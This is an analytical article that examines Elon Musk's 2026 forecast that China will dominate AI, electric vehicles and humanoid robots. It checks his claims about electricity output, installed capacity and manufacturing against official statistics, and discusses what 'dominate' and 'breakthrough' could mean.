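# Musk's warning that China will dominate AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robots

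## The interview and what Musk said

In an interview published on 5 February 2026, Elon Musk forecast that China would dominate artificial intelligence, electric vehicles and humanoid robots unless the United States made breakthrough innovations. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, competes with Chinese firms in all three industries. He based the forecast mostly on how much electricity China generates, how much ore it refines, and how large its workforce is.

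Musk was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, and John Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, who interviews founders on his show, Cheeky Pint. Both shows released the conversation with a transcript, Patel's under the title *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* and Collison's on the Cheeky Pint episode page. The transcripts differ in small cuts but have the same closing line. The chapter on China takes up less than fourteen minutes of the nearly three-hour interview. Patel titled it "Does China win by default?", while the heading in Cheeky Pint's transcript is "Why China wins by default". Early press coverage focused on other topics. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) led with American government debt.

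### What Musk's companies sell

Tesla sells electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. At the company's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that humanoid robots might eventually bring in about 80% of its revenue, according to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. In 2025, shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that, according to EVwire, requires him to raise Tesla's market value from about $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion over a decade, with milestones that include 20 million vehicles and a million Optimus robots.

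SpaceX has merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, and plans to put AI data centres (facilities full of chips that train and run AI models) into orbit. When KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It* discussed the merger a week after the interview, the company was still private and expected to sell shares later in the year, which it had done by late July. Tesla and SpaceX may also combine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's chair told the December meeting that talks were progressing but had not yet produced an agreement.

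Nearly all the remedies Musk offers for American weakness are things his companies make or intend to make. He told Patel and Collison that electricity output outside China is close to flat, that data centres on the ground will run short of power, and that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. This argument about national competition is also a sales case for SpaceX. He said that America needs Optimus to build ore refineries, and Tesla owns a lithium refinery and a nickel refinery in Texas. These interests don't make his claims false, and he has seen the obstacles first-hand while building factories in the United States. But they are a reason to check his numbers against other people's, and to examine most closely whether Optimus is the breakthrough he says America needs.

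American tariffs hurt some of Musk's business interests and help others. He criticised the tariffs on imported solar equipment, which he put at several hundred percent, and said that xAI's Colossus data centre would have been much easier to run on solar power without them. But according to *Elon Musk*, a July 2026 blog post by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the 100% American tariff on Chinese electric vehicles benefits Tesla more than any other company in its home market.

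### From solar tariffs to "utterly dominate"

The passage on China begins with Collison asking what Musk would change if he set all the rules. Musk said that the government should address anything that limits electricity supply, provided the environmental damage is not very bad, and he accepted that some tariffs are justified where another country subsidises its producers. Beyond that, he doubted that the government could do much. Collison then suggested that export bans had worked, since China was not producing leading-edge chips (the kind on which the strongest AI systems run) or leading-edge turbine engines. He asked whether there should be more bans. Musk did not address the question, and said instead that China is very advanced in most areas of manufacturing and behind in only a few.

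As an example, Musk said that China refines roughly twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, and about 98% of the gallium, which he said goes into solar cells. He said American mines dig up rock containing rare earths, a group of metals, and ship it to China, where refiners process it and other firms turn it into magnets and motor parts that are sent back to America. He said the United States lacks refineries, and that to build them "we kind of need Optimus, frankly".

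Patel drew out the assumption behind this, that China's main advantage is its supply of skilled labour and that robots would make up for it. Musk agreed, and said that China has about four times America's population. Patel then raised what is probably the best objection in the exchange. If skilled manufacturing labour determines who can build the most humanoids, China builds more of them and gets the robot workforce first. Making a million Optimus robots also seems to require the manufacturing strength that the robots are supposed to supply. Musk answered the first point with "Well, we'll see. Maybe." He answered the second by saying that a "recursive loop", in which robots help to build more robots, could close quickly and with a small number of machines, but he gave no figures for either. He added that a country making hundreds of millions of robots a year would be the most competitive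 by far.

Musk then said that America could not win "on the human front" but might have a shot at "the robot front". With a quarter of China's population and equal productivity, America would do a quarter as much work. He thought the real gap was wider, because the average work ethic is higher in China and output per person might be too. He compared America to a sports team that has grown complacent from winning for so long, and noted that the country's birth rate has been below replacement since roughly 1971. Asked why human workers couldn't run more refineries, he said they could, but people doing one job can't also do another, and America runs out of workers.

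Electric vehicles came up only when Patel asked what would happen as Chinese production grew, mentioning that BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, was reaching Tesla's volumes. Musk predicted a "massive flood" of Chinese vehicles and of most other manufactured goods. He traced this back to refining. Energy is at the base of every supply chain, he said, with mining and refining just above it, so almost any product has Chinese content. With cars, China goes all the way to the finished product.

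Musk then said he thought China's electricity output would exceed three times America's during 2026. He called electricity output a good proxy for the real economy, because factories need power to run. He concluded that China's industrial capacity, meaning how much its factories, mines and refineries can produce, would be roughly three times America's.

Patel summed up by suggesting that without "some sort of humanoid recursive miracle in the next few years", China would dominate "whether it comes to AI or manufacturing EVs or manufacturing humanoids". Musk replied, "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate."

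The list of three industries is therefore Patel's. Musk answered with one general sentence, without naming an industry, setting a date or defining dominance. The list can fairly be read into his answer, since he was accepting the summary Patel had just given and followed with a plain "Yes". But he also widened Patel's exception from a runaway growth of robots to any breakthrough innovation in the United States. When Collison suggested that robotics was the main one, Musk widened it again, to robots, AI that can act in the physical world, a million tons of cargo a year to orbit and, eventually, an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon.

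### Electricity output, installed capacity and value added

Musk's comparison depends on a few measures that are easy to confuse. Power is a rate, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours, so a heater that draws 2 kilowatts for half an hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour. For whole countries, a convenient unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. Earlier in the interview, Musk said that the United States uses half a terawatt of power on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 0.5 × 8,760, or about 4,400 TWh of energy. A country's electricity output is the energy its plants generate over a period.

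Installed capacity is the most that all the plants could deliver at one moment, usually given in gigawatts (GW). Most plants deliver less on average, and the ratio of the average to the maximum is called the capacity factor. Patel used a factor of 25% for solar power, so four terawatts of panels would supply one terawatt on average. At that rate, a gigawatt of panels yields about 2.2 TWh a year, while a gigawatt of plant with a capacity factor of 90% yields about 7.9 TWh. A country that builds mostly solar therefore adds capacity much faster than output, and the ratio between two countries can differ a lot between the two measures. The July blog post gives China a 3-to-1 advantage in "electricity capacity", while Musk's threefold figure in February was for output, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

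The last step in his reasoning goes from electricity to industry. Industrial output is usually measured by manufacturing value added, which is the worth of what factories produce minus the worth of the inputs they buy. If a plant spends $30,000 on parts, materials and power for each car and sells the car for $40,000, it adds $10,000 of value. Adding up these differences across the economy avoids counting the same steel at the mill and again in the finished car. Value added need not rise in proportion to electricity use, since an aluminium smelter uses far more electricity for each dollar of value added than a workshop that assembles robots. So whether three times the electricity means three times the industry depends partly on what each country makes.

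### How "utterly" became "completely"

Musk's sentence has also circulated with "completely dominate" in place of "utterly dominate". Deep News' *Elon Musk Predicts China's Total Dominance in AI and Manufacturing Sectors*, an English article dated 9 February, puts that wording in quotation marks. It also attributes the mention of the three industries to Musk, although Patel named them in his question. This makes the forecast look more specific than it was.

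The most likely explanation is that the quotation was translated into Chinese and back. Other quotations in the article keep the transcript's meaning but change nearly every word. Musk's remark that America might have "a shot at the robot front" becomes "in robotics, we might have a chance", and his "manufacturing powerhouse, next-level" becomes a powerhouse "operating at a higher level". A reporter working in English from the recording would be unlikely to make these changes. The article also states that Tesla plans to invest over $200 billion by 2026, which looks like a tenfold error. Chinese counts large sums in units of a hundred million, so $20 billion is "200" of those units, and a careless translator can easily turn that into 200 billion.

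All of this evidence comes from wording, and Deep News names no Chinese article as its source, so the explanation of how "completely" got in remains an inference. The change hardly affects the meaning of that sentence, but the electricity claim changed more. Musk said that Chinese output would exceed three times the American figure, while Deep News reported that it would exceed the American figure "by more than three times", which literally means more than four times as much.

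### Musk on China before and after the interview

Musk's view on robots has stayed much the same. Fortune (2025) reported in April that he expected Tesla to remain first in robotics but worried that Chinese companies would fill the rest of the world's top ten. EVMagz reported that on Tesla's earnings call in January 2026, about a week before the interview, he said that "by far, the biggest competition for humanoid robots will be from China", citing its skill at scaling up manufacturing and its good free AI models.

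Musk repeated the point in December, when a shareholder asked whether any American robot maker could compete with Tesla in volume. He answered that every company he knew of that could match Tesla's manufacturing scale was Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克谈机器人竞争最大对手* (2026). He did not rule out a newcomer from elsewhere. He added that he meant no hostility to China and that American society had long undervalued manufacturing.

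Musk's forecasts about AI have changed. In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him on the podcast *Verdict* who would win the AI race. According to The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Reveals Key For U.S. To Win AI Race Vs. China*, Musk answered that America was likely to win over the "next few years", and that afterwards the outcome would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips. Because he limited his forecast of an American win to those years, his later statements are less of a reversal than they first appear. By January 2026, on the podcast *Moonshots*, he was predicting that China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", meaning the total capacity of the chips available to train and run AI models. In the February interview he said that China's problem was a lack of chipmaking machines like those of the Dutch company ASML, which it could not buy, but that it would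 still be making "pretty compelling chips in three or four years".

Musk made his fullest later statement on 23 July 2026, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, at Tesla's Texas factory. He said there was a "good chance" that China would lead the world in AI, and he opposed a US ban on Chinese models as useless. *马斯克预测AI五年内超越人类智能，十年后人类丧失主导权* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, summarised his reasoning that AI capability is chips multiplied by electricity, and that chips are the scarce factor in China while power and cooling are scarce elsewhere. Musk now expected Chinese electricity output to reach four times America's, and thought that a Chinese breakthrough in lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, was closer than outsiders supposed.

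*马斯克说中国有望成为AI领导者马斯克看好中国大模型* (2026), from the state broadcaster's finance channel 央视财经, also altered Musk's claim. It reported him as saying that China had marked advantages in both electricity and chips, although his argument depended on China's weakness in chips. A month later he wrote on X that China was the strongest competitor of SpaceXAI, his merged AI business, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克：在 AI 领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026).

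Musk has treated chips as the deciding factor in AI since the Cruz interview, and throughout 2026 he has counted electricity and manufacturing in China's favour. In February he predicted that China would win unless the United States produced a breakthrough. In July his forecast depended on a Chinese breakthrough instead, with China leading in AI once it could make its own advanced chips. American export controls might delay that, but in Musk's view they could not prevent it.

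## What "dominate" and "breakthrough" could mean

Musk gave his argument in pieces, over several minutes of conversation. Put in order, it has six premises:

1. China generates about three times as much electricity as the United States. Musk stated this as a forecast for 2026.
2. Electricity output measures industrial capacity. Musk stated this with a hedge, calling electricity a "reasonable proxy" and the resulting comparison a rough approximation.
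3. China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. Musk stated this "as a rough guess".
4. The United States cannot match China's workforce. Musk stated this with no hedge at all: America "definitely can't win with just humans".
5. Industrial capacity decides who leads in AI, electric vehicles and humanoid robots. Musk did not state this, so the reader has to supply it.
6. Only a breakthrough could break the chain. Musk stated this as his conclusion, but the reader has to supply the reasons why nothing else would work.

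The first four premises concern size. Three times the electricity is supposed to mean three times the industrial capacity, and the claims about refining and labour explain why America couldn't close the gap by ordinary building and hiring. But all four could be true while China trailed in AI, cars or robots, so they support the forecast only if size determines who leads. Musk hardly defended that assumption.

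### Does industrial capacity decide who leads?

The step is most plausible for electric cars. Many companies know how to build one, so a country that can build them cheaply and in huge numbers has a large advantage.

Musk's statements about humanoid robots give evidence on both sides. In the February interview he named three difficulties: real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale. Only the last depends directly on industrial capacity, and he said the hand was harder than the rest of the electromechanical work combined. However, 凤凰网 reported that at Tesla's December meeting he said mass production was at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and up to a hundred times as hard in some respects. If he is right, factories will matter more than demonstrations, which favours China.

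AI fits the premise worst. By Musk's own account, China has enormous industrial capacity but can't make the best AI chips, because it can't buy ASML's lithography machines and can't yet replicate them.

He has also named different deciding factors at different times. In January he argued that electricity was replacing chips as the main constraint, according to investingLive. But earlier, on Cruz's podcast, he had treated chip factories as decisive and pointed out that almost all the advanced ones are in Taiwan, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026).

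The formula he gave in July multiplies chips by electricity, so a shortage of chips can outweigh an advantage in electricity. If China had three times America's electricity and a fifth of its AI chips, the formula would give China 3 × 1/5, or 60%, of America's AI capability. Even that overstates China's capability, because the scarcer factor sets the limit, and electricity beyond what the chips can use adds no computing power.

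The best evidence for the premise comes from another industry, clean energy. Jason Bordoff, on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, observed that China dominates clean energy supply chains, although many of the underlying innovations came from the United States. The ability to build at scale counted for more than invention. But this casts doubt on Musk's last premise. If Chinese factories can take over an American invention, a breakthrough in the United States may not be enough, because America would also have to build it at scale before China did.

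### Four senses of "dominate"

A country could dominate an industry in at least four senses. It could make the largest share of the world's output. It could hold the technical lead, with the best products or processes. It could control an input that others need, which would let it slow or stop their production by withholding that input. Or it could earn the largest share of the profit.

"China" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the country or its companies. Tesla's Shanghai factory, for example, builds cars in China but has an American owner. Musk's premises about electricity and labour concern the country, while his remarks about Tesla's rivals in robotics concern Chinese companies.

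#### Solar panels

Few countries have ever had as large a share of a major industry as China has of solar manufacturing. Solar panels start as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Factories slice it into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into panels. In 2024 China made 93.2% of the world's polysilicon, 96.6% of its wafers, 92.3% of its cells and 86.4% of its panels, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, which cites the Chinese industry association. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) gives similar figures.

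China probably has the technical lead in solar as well. Its share of solar patent filings rose from 13% in 2004 to about 65% in 2024, according to Power Peak Digest. Patent counts measure activity better than quality, but the Chinese company LONGi also holds the 34.85% efficiency record for cells that stack perovskite, a newer material, on silicon.

China's control of inputs is visible in the gap between its solar wafer and panel production. In the first half of 2026 it made 293 GW of wafers but only 201.3 GW of panels, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. Some of the difference may have gone into stock. But the same article attributes rising Chinese exports partly to the growth of manufacturing abroad, which suggests that foreign panel factories buy Chinese wafers and cells. The Chinese government could in principle cut off that supply. Individual Chinese companies have much less power to do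 so because they compete fiercely with one another.

That competition has wiped out the profits. Carrie Xiao (2026), writing in PV Tech, put the combined 2025 losses forecast by LONGi, Tongwei, JA Solar, TCL Zhonghuan and Aiko Solar at between $4.1 billion and $4.7 billion. Tongwei, LONGi and JA Solar also forecast substantial losses for the first half of 2026, which Renewables Now attributes to overcapacity and falling prices. TCL forecast a loss of 3.6 to 3.9 billion yuan, slightly smaller than a year earlier, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. Much of the benefit of Chinese output has therefore gone to panel buyers, and Musk himself called Chinese solar cells "farcically cheap".

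China could keep its lead in output despite losses on this scale. According to CSIS, hundreds of Chinese solar firms shut down in an earlier crisis, in 2012 and 2013, and two of the giants, Suntech and LDK, collapsed. The industry emerged more consolidated and more competitive. Something similar may be happening now. Clean Investment Monitor found that Chinese investment in clean-technology factories fell 70% between its 2023 peak and 2025, with solar leading the decline.

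Solar is also a counterexample to the premise that only a breakthrough could stop China. New Energy World's *Longi leads global solar rankings, but trade barriers boost rival manufacturers* (2026) reports the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that nine of the top twelve panel makers are Chinese but that trade barriers are helping their competitors in key markets. Tariffs can keep Chinese companies out of part of a market without any innovation, though they make panels more expensive for the country that imposes them and haven't changed who leads worldwide.

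#### Lithography machines

ASML is close to the opposite case. It sold 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025, and ASML (2026) reported a profit of €9.6 billion on sales of €32.7 billion, which is a few hundredths of one percent of the world economy. Yet chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and ASML is the only company that sells them, according to *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*. The same article puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 90%.

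Whether ASML has a large share of output therefore depends on how the industry is defined. It makes most of the world's lithography machines but doesn't make chips. It clearly has the technical lead and controls an input that others need. It is also very profitable. Based on the figures in heise online's *Lithography systems*, it kept about 29% of its sales as profit in 2025 and about 32% in the first quarter of 2026. About a quarter of its 2025 sales came from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines, so customers still depend on ASML after they buy.

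The Netherlands has far less electricity output, refining capacity and labor than China, so ASML's position is hard to reconcile with the idea that industrial capacity decides who leads. But ASML's dominance only lets the Dutch government, under American pressure, deny China the best machines. It doesn't make the Netherlands a leader in chips or AI. China still buys other ASML machines, which its chipmakers use for less advanced chips. It took 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

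Musk would presumably reply that this kind of control doesn't last. In a September interview with China's state broadcaster, he estimated that advances in lithography and chipmaking would let China close its gap in computing power within two to three years, 凤凰网 reported. That would be between September 2028 and September 2029, slightly earlier than the three or four years he gave Patel and Collison in February for "pretty compelling chips".

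### What each sense predicts

For the three industries in Patel's question, the four senses lead to quite different predictions.

| Sense of "dominate" | AI | Electric vehicles | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of output | China has most of the world's AI computing power | China builds most of the world's electric cars | China builds most of the world's humanoids |
| Technical lead | The most capable models are Chinese | Chinese cars are the best for their price in range, charging and software | Chinese robots can do the widest range of useful work unaided |
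| Control of an input | Others cannot train or run leading models without Chinese chips or chipmaking machines | Foreign carmakers cannot keep building without Chinese batteries, magnets or refined metals | Foreign robot makers cannot keep building without Chinese motors, magnets or other parts |
| Largest share of profit | Chinese companies earn the most from AI | Chinese carmakers earn the most from electric cars | Chinese robot makers earn the most from humanoids |

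Musk's remarks best fit dominance in output, since his points about electricity, the "massive flood" of vehicles and the number of robots are all about quantity. His points about refining also suggest control of inputs. He made no argument about profit. His statements on the technical lead suggest that he doesn't expect China to dominate in that sense, at least in robotics, where Fortune reported that he told investors to expect Tesla to stay first.

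In the output sense, dominating an industry "utterly" also takes more than having the largest share. China's 86% of solar panels would qualify, but a 35% share of another industry would not, even if every other country had less.

### What would count as a breakthrough, and by when?

Musk told Collison that scaling AI in space would take three breakthroughs: humanoid robots, AI for the physical world and launching a million tons a year to orbit. He didn't say whether one of these would be enough to stop China. If America needs all three, the exception is so hard to meet that the forecast is almost unconditional.

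The premises suggest a more useful test, which is whether an innovation frees American output from one of the limits Musk described. Capable humanoids would remove the limit on labour, and solar power in orbit would remove the limit on electricity for AI. At his figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, launching a million tons a year would add 100 GW of AI capacity each year, equal to a fifth of average American power use. An electric car with twice the range would fail the test because it would leave both limits in place. AI that does office work is harder to classify, because it adds labour but not the kind needed to run a refinery.

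The timing is just as vague, since the only timeframe is "the next few years" in Patel's question. Musk does give dates for his own plans. He expects useful Optimus robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries to outside customers around the end of that year. Terafab, Tesla and SpaceX's chip factory project, is meant to reach volume production in 2028, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). In February he expected to reach a million tons a year to orbit in three or four years. He also predicted that in five years SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity each year than the total then on Earth.

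These dates are weak evidence of when anything will happen. The same article notes that in January Musk expected China to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February, and in December he was still hoping for approval that month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes more bluntly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing." The dates are still useful for holding Musk to his forecast.

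Musk's forecast, as worded, is very hard to prove wrong. It would be wrong only if America produced no breakthrough and China still failed to dominate. The forecast has no deadline, so a defender can always say that Chinese dominance is late. If America stays ahead, the defender can pick out some American innovation afterwards and call it the breakthrough.

Fixing the terms in advance would solve both problems. A reasonable deadline is February 2031, five years after the interview and the latest date Musk gave for his plans in orbit. Dominance could mean more than half of world output, which is a lenient reading of "utterly". A million tons a year to orbit is a clear threshold for the breakthrough. A million robots a year would be too few, since China has about a billion more people than America, but ten million would be at the low end of the "tens of millions" Musk hoped for.

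On those terms, the forecast would be wrong for any industry in which China had less than half of world output in February 2031, provided that America had reached neither threshold. If America had reached either one, the forecast would be untested, and only its premises could be judged. The premises about electricity, refining and labour concern the present, so they can be checked now.

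## Electricity: is China's output three times America's, and what would that show?

China will generate about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2026, well short of the three times that Musk predicted. His figure is nearly right for installed capacity, and it also fits one common measure of factory output. His conclusion about Chinese industry is therefore more accurate than the electricity prediction he based it on.

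### Output in 2026

The most complete Chinese figures for 2026 cover consumption. China used 8,944 TWh from January to October, 3.7% more than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). It used 10,368 TWh in all of 2025 (China Information News, 2026). If consumption in November and December also grows by 3.7%, the total for 2026 will be 10,368 × 1.037, or about 10,750 TWh.

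China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Very little electricity crosses the country's borders, so generation and consumption grow at nearly the same rate (4.8% and 5.0% in 2025). Growth of 3.7% would bring generation to about 10,970 TWh in 2026.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the power sector's generation at almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, up 2.7%. Adding factories and other sites that generate mainly for their own use brings the total to 4,539 TWh, which is the fairer comparison with China's. American consumption was 4,195 TWh in 2025, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports an official forecast of 2.2% growth, which would bring consumption to about 4,290 TWh.

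| Comparison for 2026 | China (TWh) | United States (TWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, including sites that supply themselves | 10,970 | 4,539 | 2.4 |
| Generation, counting only the US power sector | 10,970 | 4,390 | 2.5 |
| Consumption | 10,750 | 4,290 | 2.5 |

The remaining differences in definition all make China's output look larger relative to America's. China's generation figure includes the electricity that power plants use to run themselves, while the EIA subtracts it. China also counts rooftop solar panels, which these American generation totals omit. China's consumption figure seems to include some electricity that never reaches a customer. It is only 2% below generation, although the Chinese grid loses 4.23% of its power in the lines, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), a machine-translated copy of the China Electricity Council's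 annual report. The true ratio is probably a little under 2.4.

The figures available in February gave Musk little reason to expect Chinese output to reach three times America's. Three weeks before the interview came out, EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) put the American power sector's output at about 4,260 TWh in 2025 and forecast growth of 1.1%, to 4,307 TWh. Three times that is about 12,900 TWh, so Chinese output would have had to grow by 22% in a single year. It had never come close to that pace in the previous five years, when consumption grew by an average of 6.6%. *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), just published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put Chinese consumption at more than double the American figure.

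### Why another official figure shows growth of only 1.8%

The reported growth rate for Chinese generation in 2026 is much lower. Generation rose by only 1.8% from January to October, to 8,290 TWh, according to National Business Daily's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026). That total is 654 TWh less than the country consumed in the same months, and China imports far less electricity than that, so the figure must leave out a lot of generation.

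The statistics bureau's monthly series leaves out small producers. It covers only industrial enterprises "above the designated size", those with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). A power company with a coal plant is included, but a household or workshop with solar panels on its roof usually isn't.

The same gap existed a year earlier. The larger producers generated 9,716 TWh in 2025, up 2.2%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026), while all producers together generated 10,575 TWh, up 4.8%. The small producers therefore generated 859 TWh. The growth rates imply that they generated roughly 580 TWh in 2024, so their output grew by nearly half. This is only an estimate, because the set of larger enterprises changes from year to year. Chinese solar generation as a whole grew by 39.8% in 2025, and rooftop solar is the most likely source of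 the small producers' rapid growth.

The consumption figure is therefore the better guide to growth in Chinese electricity. Even 3.7% may understate the trend, since some of the slowdown came from the weather. Household consumption fell by 6.4% in October, which the National Energy Administration attributes to comparison with October 2025, when a heatwave in eastern and central China increased the use of air conditioning. Industrial consumption rose by 4.1% over the ten months.

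### When the ratio could reach three

The ratio rises only as fast as Chinese growth outruns American growth. Starting from 2.45, the middle of the range in the table above, the number of years to reach three is

n = ln(3 / 2.45) ÷ ln((1 + China's growth) / (1 + US growth)).

With China growing by 5% a year and the United States by 2%, that is 0.2025 ÷ 0.0290, or about seven years. The answer depends heavily on small changes in the growth rates:

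| China's growth | US growth | Years to three | Years to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (China's average for 2021–25) | 2% | 5 | 11 |
| 5.5% | 2% | 6 | 15 |
| 5% | 2% | 7 | 17 |
| 3.7% | 1.2% (EIA forecast for 2027) | 8 | 20 |
| 3.7% | 2.7% (both at 2026 rates) | 21 | 51 |

The second row uses 2026 forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The agency's forecast for China now looks too high, as does the China Electricity Council's forecast of 5% to 6% growth. For growth to reach even 5% for the year, Chinese consumption would have to grow by about 11% in November and December.

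Even in the fastest of these cases, the ratio would be about 2.9 in 2030, so China would still be short of Musk's figure in February 2031, the deadline proposed earlier for testing his forecast. The fourfold lead he predicted in July would take at least a decade.

He had also told Patel and Collison that output outside China was close to flat. That was a reasonable exaggeration for 2025 but is less reasonable now. The IEA forecasts that world demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 from 28,600 TWh, an increase of about 1,030 TWh. At 5.5% growth, China would account for 570 TWh of that increase. The remaining 460 TWh would mean growth of about 2.5% in the rest of the world, up from roughly 1.8% in 2025. The EIA also raised its forecast for American growth in 2026 from 1.1% in January to 2.7% by November.

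### Installed capacity is close to three to one

*America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (Tillmann, 2026), a report from the American Public Power Association, puts US generating capacity at 1,370 GW in 2025. China had 3,891 GW at the end of that year, 2.8 times as much. By the end of October 2026 China had 4,160 GW, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is 3.04 times the US figure, but the dates don't match.

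American capacity has grown since then. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, 28% of it batteries, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*. Neither country's total includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. If developers had connected the other 62 GW by October and no plant had closed, the ratio would be 2.9. Tillmann also leaves out small rooftop systems, and including them would lower the ratio slightly.

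Musk may have meant capacity when he said output. But he justified the comparison by saying that factories need electricity to run, which makes output the relevant measure, because factories can use only the electricity that power plants deliver.

Chinese plants generate less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than American ones because more of that capacity is solar and wind (49%, compared with 24% in America). Dividing each source's output by its average capacity in the Chinese statistics bureau's figures for 2025 gives a capacity factor of about 90% for nuclear plants, 48% for thermal plants (mostly coal), 22% for wind and 13% for solar. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity therefore produced about seven times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar. China's solar figure is about half of the 25% that Patel assumed when he discussed solar power with Musk.

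The gap between China's generating capacity and its output is widening. Capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October, but the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 hours (8%) fewer than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily. That fall offset most of the growth in capacity. New solar panels lower the average because they produce nothing at night and because coal plants run less during the day when solar power is available. In October the larger producers' thermal output fell by 7.3% while their solar output rose by 31%.

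China could use some of this idle capacity, which is a point in Musk's favour. To generate three times America's output in 2025, it would have needed another 2,700 TWh. Its thermal plants could have supplied that by running at about 69% of capacity instead of 48%, given enough fuel and demand. In practice they couldn't all do so, because China keeps many of them for evenings and for weeks with little wind. But China could still expand industries that use a lot of electricity a good deal before it ran short of power plants, and that room to expand is closer to what "industrial capacity" means than last year's output is.

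### What China does with the electricity

Musk drew his conclusion about industry from electricity output, which he called "a good proxy for the real economy". China and the United States use electricity very differently, so the proxy is less reasonable here than it would be for two countries with similar uses.

Industry used 63% of China's electricity in the first ten months of 2026. At that share, it will use about 6,780 TWh over the year. The EIA expects American industrial customers to buy 1,059 TWh, about a quarter of national consumption, so the ratio for industry alone is 6.4. American factories and other sites also generate up to 150 TWh for themselves, and including this lowers the ratio to as little as 5.6. That is still somewhat too high, because China's industrial figure includes the electricity that power companies use themselves.

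Outside industry, the difference is much smaller. Chinese households used 1,588 TWh in 2025 and American households 1,515 TWh, although China has four times as many people. Service businesses in China used 1,994 TWh, and commercial customers in the United States used 1,493 TWh. The overall ratio of 2.4 therefore combines a large gap in industry with a much smaller one elsewhere. The American total also includes a great deal of air conditioning, which doesn't reflect how much the country can manufacture.

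Musk could have cited industrial electricity use to claim that China's lead in industry is much more than threefold. But measures of what factories produce give lower ratios.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | $19.6 trillion | about $31 trillion | 0.6 |
| GDP adjusted for price levels, 2025 | about $41 trillion | about $31 trillion | 1.3 |
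| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Electricity generation, 2026 | 10,970 TWh | 4,539 TWh | 2.4 |
| Installed capacity, October 2026 | 4,160 GW | up to 1,432 GW | 2.9 |
| Gross manufacturing output, 2020 | 35% of world | 12% of world | 2.9 |
| Industrial electricity use, 2026 | 6,780 TWh | up to 1,210 TWh | 5.6 |

China's GDP at market exchange rates comes from the statistical communiqué. The price-adjusted figures are International Monetary Fund estimates, and the value-added figures are from the World Bank. The shares of gross output come from Richard Baldwin, an economist at the IMD business school in Lausanne. He calculated in *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower* (2024) that China makes more than the next nine manufacturing countries combined.

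#### Gross output and value added

Baldwin's figure for gross output almost exactly matches the threefold lead that Musk claimed. Gross output adds up every factory's sales, so it double-counts some production. Value added avoids this, and by that measure Baldwin's figure for China's share of world manufacturing falls from 35% to 29%.

The double counting favours China because so many of its supply chains are domestic. Suppose a Chinese carmaker buys its steel, battery and motors from other Chinese factories, while an American carmaker imports the battery and motors. The two cars may sell for the same price, but the Chinese one adds much more to its country's gross output. That difference is partly real, since only China has the battery factory in this example. Gross output is a defensible choice for Musk's argument, which is about how much of the supply chain a country can handle itself.

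The value-added ratio of 1.6, by contrast, understates how much Chinese factories physically make, because the World Bank converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates and the same goods often cost less in China. Producer prices in Chinese industry also fell by 2.6% in 2025, so the value grew by less than the volume.

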